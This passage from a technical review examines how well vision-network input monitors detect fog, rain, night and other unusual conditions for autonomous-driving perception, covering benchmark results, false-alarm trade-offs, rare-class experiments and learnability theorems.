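The scoring method matters about as much as the network. Grounding DINO misses 83% of the painted-in objects with average cosine similarity, but only 2% with the flow. For CLIP, average cosine similarity is sometimes better, missing 9% of the night images while the flow misses 23%. The lowest miss rate for real rain, 14%, comes from CLIP with a support vector machine. Nineteen networks and five scores make 95 combinations, and an engineer without bad-weather images to test them on cannot count on picking the best. The figures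 for Grounding DINO with a flow are somewhat too favorable, because Keser and colleagues singled out this combination after seeing the results.

Features from large pretrained networks worked much better than the codes of autoencoders trained only on Cityscapes, which missed at least 81% of the synthetic rain images with every scoring method. Networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs also did better than one might expect. One of them, a SwinB with a flow, missed 5% of the synthetic rain images and 35% of the denser fog images. It fell much further behind on the painted-in objects, missing 53%.

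Keser and colleagues appear to have made a copying error in their results for RN50, CLIP's smallest network. Their main results give it a miss rate of 0.53 in denser fog with a flow, but their appendix gives 0.23 and lists 0.53 under the support vector machine. If the appendix is right, CLIP's version is about as good in fog as the ImageNet-trained version, which had a miss rate of 0.25.

Detecting strong changes in weather does not always require a separate vision network. GradNorm, which uses gradients from inside the perception network itself, missed 6% of the denser fog and none of the synthetic rain, but it missed 94% of the painted-in objects.

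### Why the networks differ

DINO and DINOv2 learn from altered copies of the same photograph. Training crops each copy differently, changes its colours and brightness, and pushes the network towards the same output for all of them. If this worked perfectly, a change in colour or brightness would leave the features unchanged, and no monitor using those features could detect it.

Several studies support part of this explanation. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that stronger colour changes during training left less information about an image's colours in the features. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) replaced the usual random colour changes with more realistic ones, and the resulting features were robust to changes in the light source. This robustness helps a network recognise an object at noon and at dusk, but a lighting monitor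 needs features that change with the light. *Feature Dropout* (2022) makes a similar point about brightness, which training programs routinely alter even though a network needs it to tell the time of day.

The loss of information is only partial. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), the projector keeps networks trained this way from becoming perfectly insensitive to the changes. The projector is a small set of extra layers that engineers use in training and normally discard afterwards, so the features come from a layer before the point where training pushes the network hardest to ignore the changes.

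Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They froze 47 vision networks and trained a linear classifier to predict from the networks' features how each picture had been taken or processed. Networks trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, retained the most of this information. With many of them, the classifier could identify which of six JPEG compression levels had been used on an image with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. Networks trained on altered copies of images, including DINO and DINOv2, generally retained the least.

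Ramos and colleagues also looked for traces of the camera and its settings, including exposure. They masked 95% of each image to keep the classifier from using the content of the scene. The differences between families were smaller here, and for some settings the networks trained on altered copies did best. They then trained a CLIP-type network with and without altered copies, and the alterations reduced the traces. That experiment supports a causal link, although they say they cannot definitively identify the source of the differences. They didn't test fog, rain or darkness.

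This explanation fits the gap between CLIP and DINOv2 but not the gap between DINO and DINOv2. DINO and DINOv2 both learned from altered copies, yet DINO misses only 9% of the denser synthetic fog while DINOv2 misses 70%. DINO also beats CLIP on synthetic fog and flare, though CLIP is far better on real fog and snow. Something besides insensitivity to colour must matter, perhaps the size and variety of the training data. Keser and colleagues report that DINOv2's training data included both Cityscapes and ACDC. They mention this to rule out an unfair advantage, and DINOv2's poor results suggest it gained none.

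Grounding DINO may benefit from how Keser and colleagues extracted its features. They joined the outputs of its last three layers, and earlier layers usually preserve more of an image's fine detail. It was also trained to locate objects precisely, which may preserve detail that a network can discard when trained only to describe the whole picture. Nobody has tested these two explanations separately.

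A network can be a poor weather monitor and still be good at recognising unfamiliar content. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2, without further training, beat the other vision networks by a large margin on standard tests. These tests mostly concern unfamiliar kinds of object. Features that barely change with the light help on them, because a familiar object in odd lighting won't cause a false alarm. Engineers who choose a network by its rank on such tests could therefore end up with one that misses most fog.

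### Whether the monitor detects weather or the camera

For their ACDC tests, Keser and colleagues fitted the monitor to clear-weather images from ACDC and set the threshold on other clear-weather images from the same collection. Their appendix describes this procedure, and their conference poster is consistent with it, but the conference paper reads as if they had compared rainy images from ACDC with clear ones from Cityscapes. That would be a poor test because the two collections also differ in country and camera, and a monitor could flag every ACDC image for those reasons alone.

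ACDC is well suited to this because Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route twice, once in bad conditions and once in clear daytime weather, and paired the images by satellite positioning. They also kept the training and validation routes apart, so the monitor was tested on places it had not been fitted to. It accepted 95% of the clear images from those places, and neither the country nor the camera model can explain its alarms in bad weather.

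The remaining difference is the camera's position. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera in front of the windscreen for the clear and night-time drives but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so reflections or a slight tint from the glass could have contributed to the alarms. However, the glass alone does not reliably trigger an alarm, since the rainy images were also taken through it and Grounding DINO missed 35% of them. The glass also can't explain the alarms at night, when the camera was in the same position as on the clear drives and the monitor still caught 98% of the images.

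The ACDC results also come from small samples of severe conditions. The validation set has only 100 images each for fog, rain and snow, and 106 for night. With 100 images, a measured miss rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of their recordings where the condition was intense, so the tests provide little evidence about mild fog or light snow on real roads.

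Keser and colleagues do not report how a monitor fitted to Cityscapes would score ACDC's clear images, but a related test suggests it would flag many of them. They applied their Cityscapes monitors to the Indian Driving Dataset, a collection of road scenes from across India. When paired with a flow, the networks they highlight from the CLIP, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO families flagged practically every image. The Indian scenes contain unfamiliar objects as well as different roads, so one would expect more alarms than in Swiss scenes, but most of the Indian scenes presumably show ordinary traffic.

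The camera could contribute too. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used vision networks to find the matching picture of each scene. One network found the match almost every time when the distractors came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the query. In that network's features, photos of different scenes from the same type of camera can be more similar than photos of the same scene from different types. A manufacturer that changes its camera, or sells the car in another country, may therefore have to refit the monitor before it can rely on the weather alarms.

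### Filtering Indian road images

Keser and colleagues also tested whether filtering out unusual images makes a perception network more accurate. The network, DeepLabv3+, assigns each pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or person. They ran three versions trained on Cityscapes on the Indian images. Because the usual threshold would have rejected almost all the Indian images, they ranked them by the probability that Grounding DINO and the flow assigned them, and kept the top 75%, 50% or 25%.

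They measured accuracy as mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the intersection over union is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The mIoU is the average of this ratio over the classes.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Top 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
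| Top 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Top 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

Accuracy rises at every step for all three versions, so the ranking carries some information about errors. But with ResNet-50, discarding three quarters of the images raises mIoU by only 5.8 points. If mIoU were a simple average over images, which is only roughly true, the discarded images would score about 41.6, compared with 49.4 for those kept, so most of the rejected predictions would be nearly as good as the accepted ones. The average share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly rises only from 62.84% to 65.19%.

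Keser and colleagues didn't compare this filter with a simpler one, such as a limit on brightness, or with one based on the perception network's own confidence. The images most like Cityscapes may also just show emptier, tidier streets that are easier for any network. Because the test covers a new country, it doesn't show whether the monitor picks out the foggy or rainy images that a perception network gets wrong.

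A later study suggests that the perception network's output may be a better guide to its errors. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, examined LaneSegNet, which maps the surrounding lanes from camera images. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to the network's own features, which makes this an internal-value monitor, but the score works the same way. The score predicted which maps would have large geometric errors with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73, depending on the features. A small network trained to predict errors from the same kind of features reached 0.78, and one that used only the finished map reached 0.825. Adding the features to the finished map brought no clear improvement.

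Advani and colleagues' density score was only moderately good at finding LaneSegNet's mistakes, even though it had direct access to that network. They did not test a separate vision network, which could contain information that LaneSegNet lacks.

### Running time

Large vision networks need a lot of computing power. Keser and colleagues timed theirs on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card, with images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels.

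| Network | Images per second |
|---|---|
| CLIP (RN50) | 63.7 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 47.6 |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 42.7 |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 31.2 |
| Grounding DINO (SwinT) | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 16.3 |

SwinB, the network with the best results, is also the slowest. It processes 16.3 images a second, or one every 61 milliseconds. That is fast enough for the earlier example, where images arrive every tenth of a second, but too slow for a camera that records 30 images a second, and the car's computer also has to run the perception network. These times cover only computing the features, but scoring them with a mixture or a flow adds comparatively little.

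Keser and colleagues suggest checking only one in every few images or shrinking the images first. Fog and darkness usually last long enough for the monitor to catch them even if it skips some images, but it might miss a sudden glare. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, which could hide faint noise or small drops on the lens. Keser and colleagues did not measure how shrinking affects the miss rates.

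### New weather, with no test of rare weather

Like the earlier experiments, these tested new conditions rather than rare ones, because Cityscapes contains almost no bad weather and the ACDC monitors were trained only on clear images.

A pretrained network makes "rare" ambiguous because the monitor depends on two sets of training data. CLIP's 400 million images surely include many of fog, which probably helps, since a network that has learned to represent fog is more likely to give foggy streets distinctive features. Whether the monitor treats those features as normal depends on the much smaller set of images to which engineers fitted the mixture or flow, where fog may still be rare or absent.

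Testing rare weather would take little extra work because the vision network stays fixed. Researchers would only need to add foggy images to the ordinary ones, refit the density model and measure the miss rate again, starting with a foggy share of 0.2%, as in BDD100K, and repeating the test as the share rises.

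## Why a rare condition can pass as normal

Without tests on rare weather, the claim that it escapes input monitors rests mainly on reasoning, and the reasoning needs four premises:

1. An input monitor judges each image on its own.
2. Engineers choose its threshold according to how many false alarms users will tolerate.
3. A mild or local change moves the score by less than ordinary scenes differ from one another.
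4. Engineers have too few examples of rare conditions to build a better score.

Together, these premises imply that many images of rare conditions will pass as normal. But only the last one is about rarity. The other three apply equally to a light haze that occurs every day, and they give no reason to expect a monitor to miss dense fog.

### One image at a time

A pale picture with little contrast could result from fog, a concrete road under cloud, or a smeared lens. A monitor that scores only the picture may be unable to distinguish these causes. But Cheng and colleagues list other ways to detect errors, including comparison with a second sensor, checks against physical laws and checks for consistency over time.

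One image can also carry more information than the premise suggests. Becker and colleagues, who counted the foggy images in BDD100K, trained a monitor to predict how well a person detector works in the current condition. They degraded 7,836 photographs in 17 ways, each at the three strongest of five severities, and measured the detector's precision (the share of its detections that are right) and recall (the share of people it finds). The monitor then had to use a single image to predict the curve relating precision to recall.

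Always predicting the average curve gave a mean error of 0.128. Using one image cut the error to 0.053, and using 32 images from the same condition cut it to 0.044, about the lowest possible with any number of images. One image therefore gave 88% of the possible improvement. However, the monitor's training included all 17 types of degradation. The monitor also used the detector's internal values, so it was not an input monitor.

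### How the limit on false alarms affects detection

Take the earlier bell-curve example, in which a condition raises the average score by d standard deviations. If the threshold is t standard deviations above the ordinary average, the monitor catches

catch rate = 1 − Φ(t − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The AUROC is Φ(d/√2), because the difference between two independent scores varies √2 times as much as either score. The table gives the catch rate for several limits on false alarms.

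| d | AUROC | 5% false alarms | 1% | 0.1% | One an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% | 46% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | >99.9% | 99.6% | 97% | 83% |

The last column assumes ten independent images a second. An hour of driving produces 36,000 images, so limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a t of 4.03. A condition with a d of 3 has an AUROC of 0.98, which would be an excellent result in a research paper, but at that t the monitor flags only 15% of its images.

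The last column is too pessimistic because it treats a car's images as independent. False alarms tend to come in runs, since one odd scene fills many consecutive images. If each run lasts ten seconds, allowing one run an hour means allowing false alarms on 0.28% of images, which raises the catch rate at a d of 3 to 59%.

The number of false alarms passengers will tolerate also depends on what the car does after an alarm. They might accept a slight drop in speed many times an hour, but not an emergency stop. A milder response therefore lets engineers lower the threshold, although a lower threshold still causes more false alarms. Real scores could also reach extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts. Engineers would then have to raise the threshold, which would lower the catch rate.

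### Small changes in varied scenes

In the earlier brightness example, the average brightness of ordinary images has a standard deviation of 25. Suppose glare from low sun covers 2% of an image and makes those pixels 120 units brighter. The image's average brightness rises by only 2.4 units, a d of about 0.1. With 1% false alarms, the monitor catches 1.3% of such images, barely more than the 1% of ordinary images it flags, even if the glare hides a pedestrian.

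Engineers can choose a score that responds more strongly to the glare. They could divide the image into 50 tiles and check the brightness of each. If the glare fills one tile, and a tile's brightness has a standard deviation of 50, d rises to 2.4 for that tile. The monitor now has 50 chances to raise a false alarm, so each tile needs a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.02%. Even with that limit, the catch rate rises to about 13%.

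A monitor can also compare an image only with others taken in similar circumstances. If the time of day explains three quarters of the variance in a score, comparing images taken at similar times halves the standard deviation and doubles d. For a condition with a d of 1.5, this raises the catch rate at 1% false alarms from 20% to 75%.

The premise therefore applies to a particular score and a particular severity. Ferreira and colleagues rate simple monitors as good at detecting weather, but they also say that techniques for dealing with changes in appearance depend heavily on how much noise the data contain. The runway monitor's results fit this, since it missed most errors in light fog but few in dense fog.

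Many weak signals can also add up to a strong one. Suppose nine independent measurements each rise by one standard deviation in haze. Their sum rises by nine units and has a standard deviation of three, so d is 3 and the monitor catches 75% of hazy inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate. But an engineer must know that haze raises all nine measurements to add them this way. Otherwise, the monitor can add the squared deviations, which treats rises and falls alike but catches only about 28% of hazy inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

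### Too few examples

Engineers learn from examples how a condition changes an image, and driving datasets contain very different amounts of bad weather. *DriveDiTFit* (Tu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) lists the shares of bad weather in five of them. A dash means that the paper lists no share.

| Collection | Rain | Snow | Fog | Night | Dawn or dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | – | – | – | – | – |
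| nuScenes | 21.9% | – | – | 11.6% | – |
| Waymo | 0.6% | – | – | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Zenseact | 15.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| BDD100K | 6.9% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 40.4% | 7.2% |

Rain is 36 times as common in nuScenes as in Waymo, and training on either gives a network no examples of snow. The figure for fog in BDD100K is slightly lower than the 0.19% calculated from Becker and colleagues' count. Both figures may also leave out some fog, because the weather in some BDD100K images is labeled "undefined".

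A rough calculation shows how the number of examples limits a score. Suppose a vision network describes each image with K independent features, and fog shifts the whole feature vector by δ standard deviations in some direction. Engineers estimate the direction by averaging n foggy vectors and subtracting the ordinary average, which they know accurately. Each feature in their estimate has a random error of 1/√n. Scoring images along the estimated direction gives a separation of roughly

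d = δ² / √(δ² + K/n)

With 768 features and a δ of 3, the results at 1% false alarms are as follows.

| Independent foggy examples | d | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 48 | 1.8 | 30% |
| 130 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 71% |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 75% |

Only 48 of the 130 foggy training images in BDD100K were taken in daytime, so a detector for daytime fog would have less than half the catch rate that the features allow.

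The same formula leads to a serious objection, which is that too few examples for one score may be plenty for another. With four well-chosen measurements instead of 768 features, and the same δ, 48 examples give a d of 2.99, practically the same as an unlimited number would give.

Engineers can also manufacture examples. Becker and colleagues turned their 7,836 photographs into more than 400,000 training images, and Tu and colleagues adapted an image generator to produce driving scenes in chosen weather and light. Artificial weather is an imperfect substitute for real weather, but it can at least indicate whether fog raises or lowers a score. For well-known conditions such as fog, rain and snow, the shortage of examples is therefore the weakest part of the argument. It matters more for conditions that nobody thought to photograph or simulate.

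### A limit on detecting familiar conditions

A separate argument applies to any condition that is present in the training data, however strongly it changes the image. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on a share a of data like its training data, and a condition makes up a share p of those data. If the monitor catches a share c of the images in that condition, these alarms alone make up p × c of all the data. They cannot exceed the total share of alarms, so

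p × c ≤ a, and therefore c ≤ a/p

If a monitor raises an alarm on 0.1% of all images and a rare condition appears in 1% of them, the monitor can flag at most 10% of the images that show the condition. In 100,000 images, for example, there are 100 alarms and 1,000 images of the condition. Even if every alarm falls on one of those 1,000 images, the other 900 pass without an alarm.

The proof holds for any score, so a better score or a larger network cannot beat the limit. The next table applies the limit to the BDD100K training images.

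| Condition | Share of images | Most it can catch at a = 1% | At a = 0.1% | At one alarm an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 40% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.007% |
| Snow | 7.9% | 13% | 1.3% | 0.035% |
| Fog | 0.19% | No limit | 54% | 1.5% |

The limit is tightest for night, the most common of these conditions, and loosest for fog. As far as this argument goes, rarer conditions are easier to detect. When p is smaller than a, the monitor could flag every image in the condition without using all its allowed alarms. For a new condition, p is zero and the limit disappears. The argument therefore applies to conditions that are somewhat uncommon in training but not extremely rare, though if few enough alarms are allowed, it applies even to the 130 foggy images in BDD100K.

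This limit stays the same where fog is more common on the road. On a coast where fog covers the road on a third of mornings, a monitor that flags 0.1% of BDD100K images still catches at most 54% of the foggy images, provided the fog looks like the fog in BDD100K. Images of denser coastal fog could get higher scores, and the monitor could then catch more than 54% of them.

Engineers can avoid the limit by no longer counting fog as ordinary. If they remove the foggy images before fitting the monitor and choosing its threshold, alarms in fog no longer count toward a, and the monitor can flag every foggy image. They need weather labels to do this, and they must accept that the car will raise alarms throughout every foggy drive.

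They might still want those alarms, because a condition can be present in training without the network having learned it well. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with rare kinds of object. A classifier was trained on 100 kinds of object, some with 100 times as many pictures as others. It recognised 61% of test images from the more common half of the classes but only 18% from the rarer half. A monitor that accepts everything resembling the training data would accept images of those rarer classes too.

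### Experiments with rare classes

Machine-learning researchers call an image collection "long-tailed" if a few classes supply most of the images and many classes supply only a few each. Several groups have tested how training on such collections affects the detection of unknown objects. Their monitors use a classifier's internal values or output, so the results apply only indirectly to input monitors.

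*Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on the ordinary CIFAR-10 collection and on a long-tailed version, in which aeroplanes, the most common class, have 100 times as many training images as trucks, the rarest. Trucks make up about 0.4% of the training images, similar to the share of fog in BDD100K.

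One of the methods, outlier exposure, adds unlabeled outside images to the training data and teaches the classifier to give every class the same probability for them. At test time, low confidence triggers the alarm. The method's miss rate at 95% acceptance rose from 15% with balanced training data to 35% with long-tailed data. For plain classifier confidence, it rose from 53% to 66%. All six methods got worse, by 14 to 30 percentage points. The long-tailed version has only about a quarter as many images, so some of the increase may come from having less data.

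Wang and colleagues found that the features of rare classes, such as horses and ships, overlapped heavily with those of unknown objects, while the features of common classes were distinct from them. They conclude that a monitor is more likely to raise false alarms on rare classes, which is the opposite of letting them pass as normal.

Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, found that images from rare classes got much higher anomaly scores than images from common ones, and that the classifier often assigned unknown objects to a common class with high confidence. They give images from outside the known classes a class of their own and train the network to separate it from both the common and the rare classes. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined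 Separate Class Learning*, refine this method by selecting equal numbers of outside images that resemble common classes, rare classes and neither.

Comparing such remedies across papers is risky. For outlier exposure on long-tailed CIFAR-10, Miao and colleagues report a miss rate of 53%, while Wang and colleagues report 35%, although their AUROC values are almost identical. The two groups probably calculate the miss rate differently.

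Udayangani and colleagues made the largest improvement on the smaller collections. They start with a network pretrained on other photographs and link each image to those with the most similar features. A second network then combines the features of linked images. The table shows the average miss rate at 95% acceptance.

| Long-tailed training collection | Outlier exposure | Udayangani and colleagues |
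|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 88% | 82% |

On CIFAR-10, neither pretraining nor linking helped by itself, with miss rates of 36% and 39%. Using both reduced the miss rate to 14%, and adjusting the pretrained network's internal values to the new data lowered it further to 11%. The links also connect test images to one another, so an image's score depends partly on which other images are in the test. A car that judges each image alone could not use the method in this form.

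These experiments suggest that rare training images can cause a monitor to miss new conditions. Rare but acceptable images get high scores, so engineers raise the threshold to accept them, and some unknown images then fall below it too. In the same way, a few foggy images in the training data could make smoke or a dirty lens harder to detect.

The test sets also contain equal numbers of every class, unlike what a car would meet on the road. Trucks make up 10% of the test images, so a monitor that flags 5% of ordinary test images can flag at most half of the trucks. If trucks were as rare on the road as in training, the monitor could flag every truck without flagging more than 5% of images. None of these tests involves weather, which changes how both common and rare objects look.

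### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some theorems appear to show that detecting unusual images is impossible in general. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask when an algorithm that trains only on ordinary data can succeed. They consider families of situations, each of which pairs an ordinary distribution with an unusual one. They call detection learnable for a given family and a given set of classifiers if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error those classifiers can achieve. The same algorithm must do this in every situation in the family, at a rate fixed in advance.

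Detection is provably not learnable across every possible pair of ordinary and unusual image distributions. The main obstacle is overlap between the two. Suppose 1% of ordinary images and half of unusual ones are hazy, and all other images are easy to tell apart. Let α be the share of unusual images among everything the car meets. Accepting hazy images misclassifies α/2 of all images, while rejecting them misclassifies (1 − α)/100. Accepting is better when α is below about 2%, and rejecting is better above that. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which choice is right.

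Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable:

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on ordinary images + α × lowest error on unusual images

In the haze example, a rule that accepts every image makes no errors on ordinary images, and a rule that rejects every image makes none on unusual ones, so the right side is zero. No single rule avoids both kinds of error, so the left side is above zero and the condition fails.

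Detection can fail even without overlap, because unusual images could lie in any gap between the training examples, arbitrarily close to ordinary ones. Fang and colleagues prove that, for the standard neural networks they analyse, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, but this helps little in practice because even a grey image of 100 pixels has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions.

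Detection can, however, be learnable if every unusual image is at least some fixed distance from all ordinary ones. Fang and colleagues note that a nearest-neighbour method then works under suitable conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the amount of training data needed depend on the situation. They prove that a lack of overlap between the distributions of ordinary and unusual images is still insufficient, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if the two distributions are a fixed distance apart, or if they don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

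The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every kind of unusual data. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar results for AUROC and concludes that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". The theorems do not rule out a good fog detector, and they do not give an error rate for any particular monitor.

The theorems also barely address rare weather. Fang and colleagues define unusual data as data from unknown classes, which excludes a foggy street full of familiar cars. One could apply the reasoning about overlap to fog, but any fog in the training data would then count as ordinary, and an alarm on it would count as an error. The theorems therefore do not prove that rare conditions must escape input monitors.

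### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that catches most images of a rare condition can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a condition appears in 1 of every 1,000 images, and the monitor flags 75% of those images and 1% of all others. In 100,000 images, it would correctly flag 75 of the 100 that show the condition and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Only 75 of the 1,074 alarms, about 7%, would be correct.

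A higher threshold increases this share but makes the monitor miss more of the condition. With the same bell curves and a d of 3, half of the alarms are right at a false alarm rate of about 0.034%, but the monitor then catches only about 34% of the condition. A driver who gets mostly false alarms may start to ignore them, and a car that responds automatically will mostly slow down unnecessarily.

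The problem depends on how common the condition is where the car drives. If a third of the images on a coastal road are foggy, 97% of the alarms from the original monitor are correct. Engineers could therefore use a lower threshold in places and seasons where fog is likely.

### How little fog a test set contains

The validation set of BDD100K has 10,000 images, of which 13 are foggy. Seven of these were taken at night, five in daytime and one at dawn or dusk. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) used BDD100K to test object detectors in real weather but left out fog, because results from 13 images "cannot be seen as representative in any way". It compared 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy conditions.

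If a monitor catches 12 of the 13 foggy images (92%), the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 64% to 99.8%. Even catching all 13 would leave the true rate uncertain, since a monitor with a true catch rate of 79% would do so about one time in twenty. The single image at dawn or dusk provides almost no information about that combination.

Adding more images from the same drives helps less than one might expect, because consecutive images are so alike. If m drives supply k images each, and results within a drive have a correlation of ρ, the test is about as informative as

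m × k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent images. Ten foggy drives with 1,000 images each give 10,000 images. At a ρ of 0.5, they are worth only 20 independent ones. If the monitor catches 75% of the images, treating all 10,000 as independent gives a confidence interval from about 74% to 76%. With 20 independent images, the interval runs from about 51% to 91%.

Engineers would need 29 independent foggy drives without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises an alarm on at least 90% of foggy drives. To show with the same confidence that it does so on at least 99%, they would need 299. If one drive in 500 is foggy, collecting 29 foggy drives by ordinary driving takes about 14,500 drives.

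## The difference between an unusual image and a wrong prediction

As the invented counts for 1,000 test images showed, a monitor can flag every foggy image and still miss many of the perception network's errors. Those errors come from images outside the network's model scope. If f(x) is the network's answer for image x and Ω(x) is the true answer, then

model scope of f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

This definition comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a runtime monitor should flag the images outside this set, whether or not those images look unusual. For a pedestrian detector trained without any snow, there are four cases:

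| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | A sunny street, where the network finds everyone on the crossing | A sunny street, where the network misses a man in the deep shade of a van |
| Unusual image | Light snow, where the network still finds everyone | Heavy snow, where the network misses a woman in a white coat |

A perfect detector of unusual images raises an alarm for both snowy scenes, while a perfect detector of errors raises one for the man in the shade and the woman in the white coat. The first detector's needless alarm in light snow reduces availability, and its failure to flag the man in the shade adds to the residual hazard.

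### One image, two networks

Suppose two networks process the same 100 snowy images. Network A gets 90 right. Network B gets 50 right, all of which A also gets right. On the other 40 images that A gets right, an alarm is correct in a car that uses B and a mistake in a car that uses A. A monitor fitted only to images makes the same decision in both cars, so it is wrong in one of them on each of these 40 images. It therefore makes at least 20 mistakes in one of the cars. A better score would not help, because neither the monitor's input nor its training data depends on which network the car uses.

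Such a monitor can still be useful if heavier snow causes more errors. It can rank snowy scenes from light to heavy, and the images it scores as most unusual will contain more errors on average. This may be why filtering out unusual images of Indian roads made segmentation somewhat more accurate. But networks start to fail at different amounts of snow, and the monitor has no information about when a particular network will fail. The ranking also fails when the damage comes from something the monitor doesn't measure, as with frosted blur in the runway experiment.

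### Grading monitors on the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues tested whether monitors that are good at detecting unusual images are also good at detecting wrong predictions. They paired each of three collections of ordinary images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with nine collections of unusual ones. Three of the nine contained unfamiliar content, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the test images, and three were adversarial attacks, in which a program makes small changes designed to cause errors. They used two networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, which made 54 tests.

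The study began with an imaginary monitor that recognises every unusual image and never flags an ordinary one. When the unusual images had unfamiliar content, this monitor typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also makes mistakes on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the unusual images had changed in appearance or came from an attack. It also rejected many correct predictions on images whose appearance had changed.

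One of their examples gives a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images at several brightness levels. The network gets 93.7% of the unchanged images right. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, assuming a test set with equal numbers of unchanged and brightened images and a monitor that flags exactly the brightened ones.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Errors caught | Alarms where the network was wrong |
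|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At a factor of 2, four in five alarms discard a correct answer. Guérin and colleagues also use this example to question the idea of an unusual image, since no particular brightness separates ordinary images from unusual ones.

They then compared six real monitors, none of which is an input monitor. Two of them, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, use the network's internal values. Outside-the-Box records the range of each value in training. The other four use the network's output. One takes the highest class probability, or confidence, and another computes an "energy" from the raw outputs. The last two combine these scores with ReAct, which caps very large internal values.

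The monitors ranked differently depending on whether they were graded on catching errors or on catching unusual images. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out as much at catching unusual images. Adding ReAct also helped most clearly when the monitors were graded on errors. Guérin and colleagues conclude that tests on unusual images are not a reliable way to choose a monitor for catching errors. Every monitor except Outside-the-Box needs a threshold, and they gave each one the threshold that worked best on the test, so a real system would probably do worse.

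They also found that Outside-the-Box works better when it is fitted only to training images that the network classifies correctly. This raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%. Engineers could fit an input monitor in the same way, but they might have few images to remove, since one of the networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images.

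### Which findings have held up

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, made a similar comparison with larger photographs, nine detectors and 13 networks. Like the six monitors above, these detectors use a network's internal values or output. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors on one pair of collections, first for recognising unfamiliar objects and then wrong predictions.

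| Detector | Unfamiliar objects | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.883 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.892 |
| Confidence | 0.846 | 0.900 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.804 |

ASH-B drops from first to sixth of the nine, and plain confidence rises from sixth to first. Confidence was also the best detector of errors in the other four comparisons. Yang and colleagues list four earlier studies, including the one by Guérin and colleagues, that found no newer detector better than confidence at detecting errors.

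The main conclusion, that the two standards rank detectors differently, has therefore held up on larger images and with other detectors. ReAct, however, lost its advantage and was among the weakest detectors of errors here, possibly because its settings did not suit all 13 networks.

Yang and colleagues also examined why Max-Logit, which uses the network's largest raw output, detects unfamiliar objects better than confidence does in some tests but is worse at detecting errors. Both methods gave unfamiliar objects nearly the same ranks. Max-Logit did better in those tests because it rated ordinary images that the network had misclassified as less unusual than confidence did. This helps if the goal is to accept every ordinary image, but it makes errors harder to catch.

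### Whether a monitor should flag weather at all

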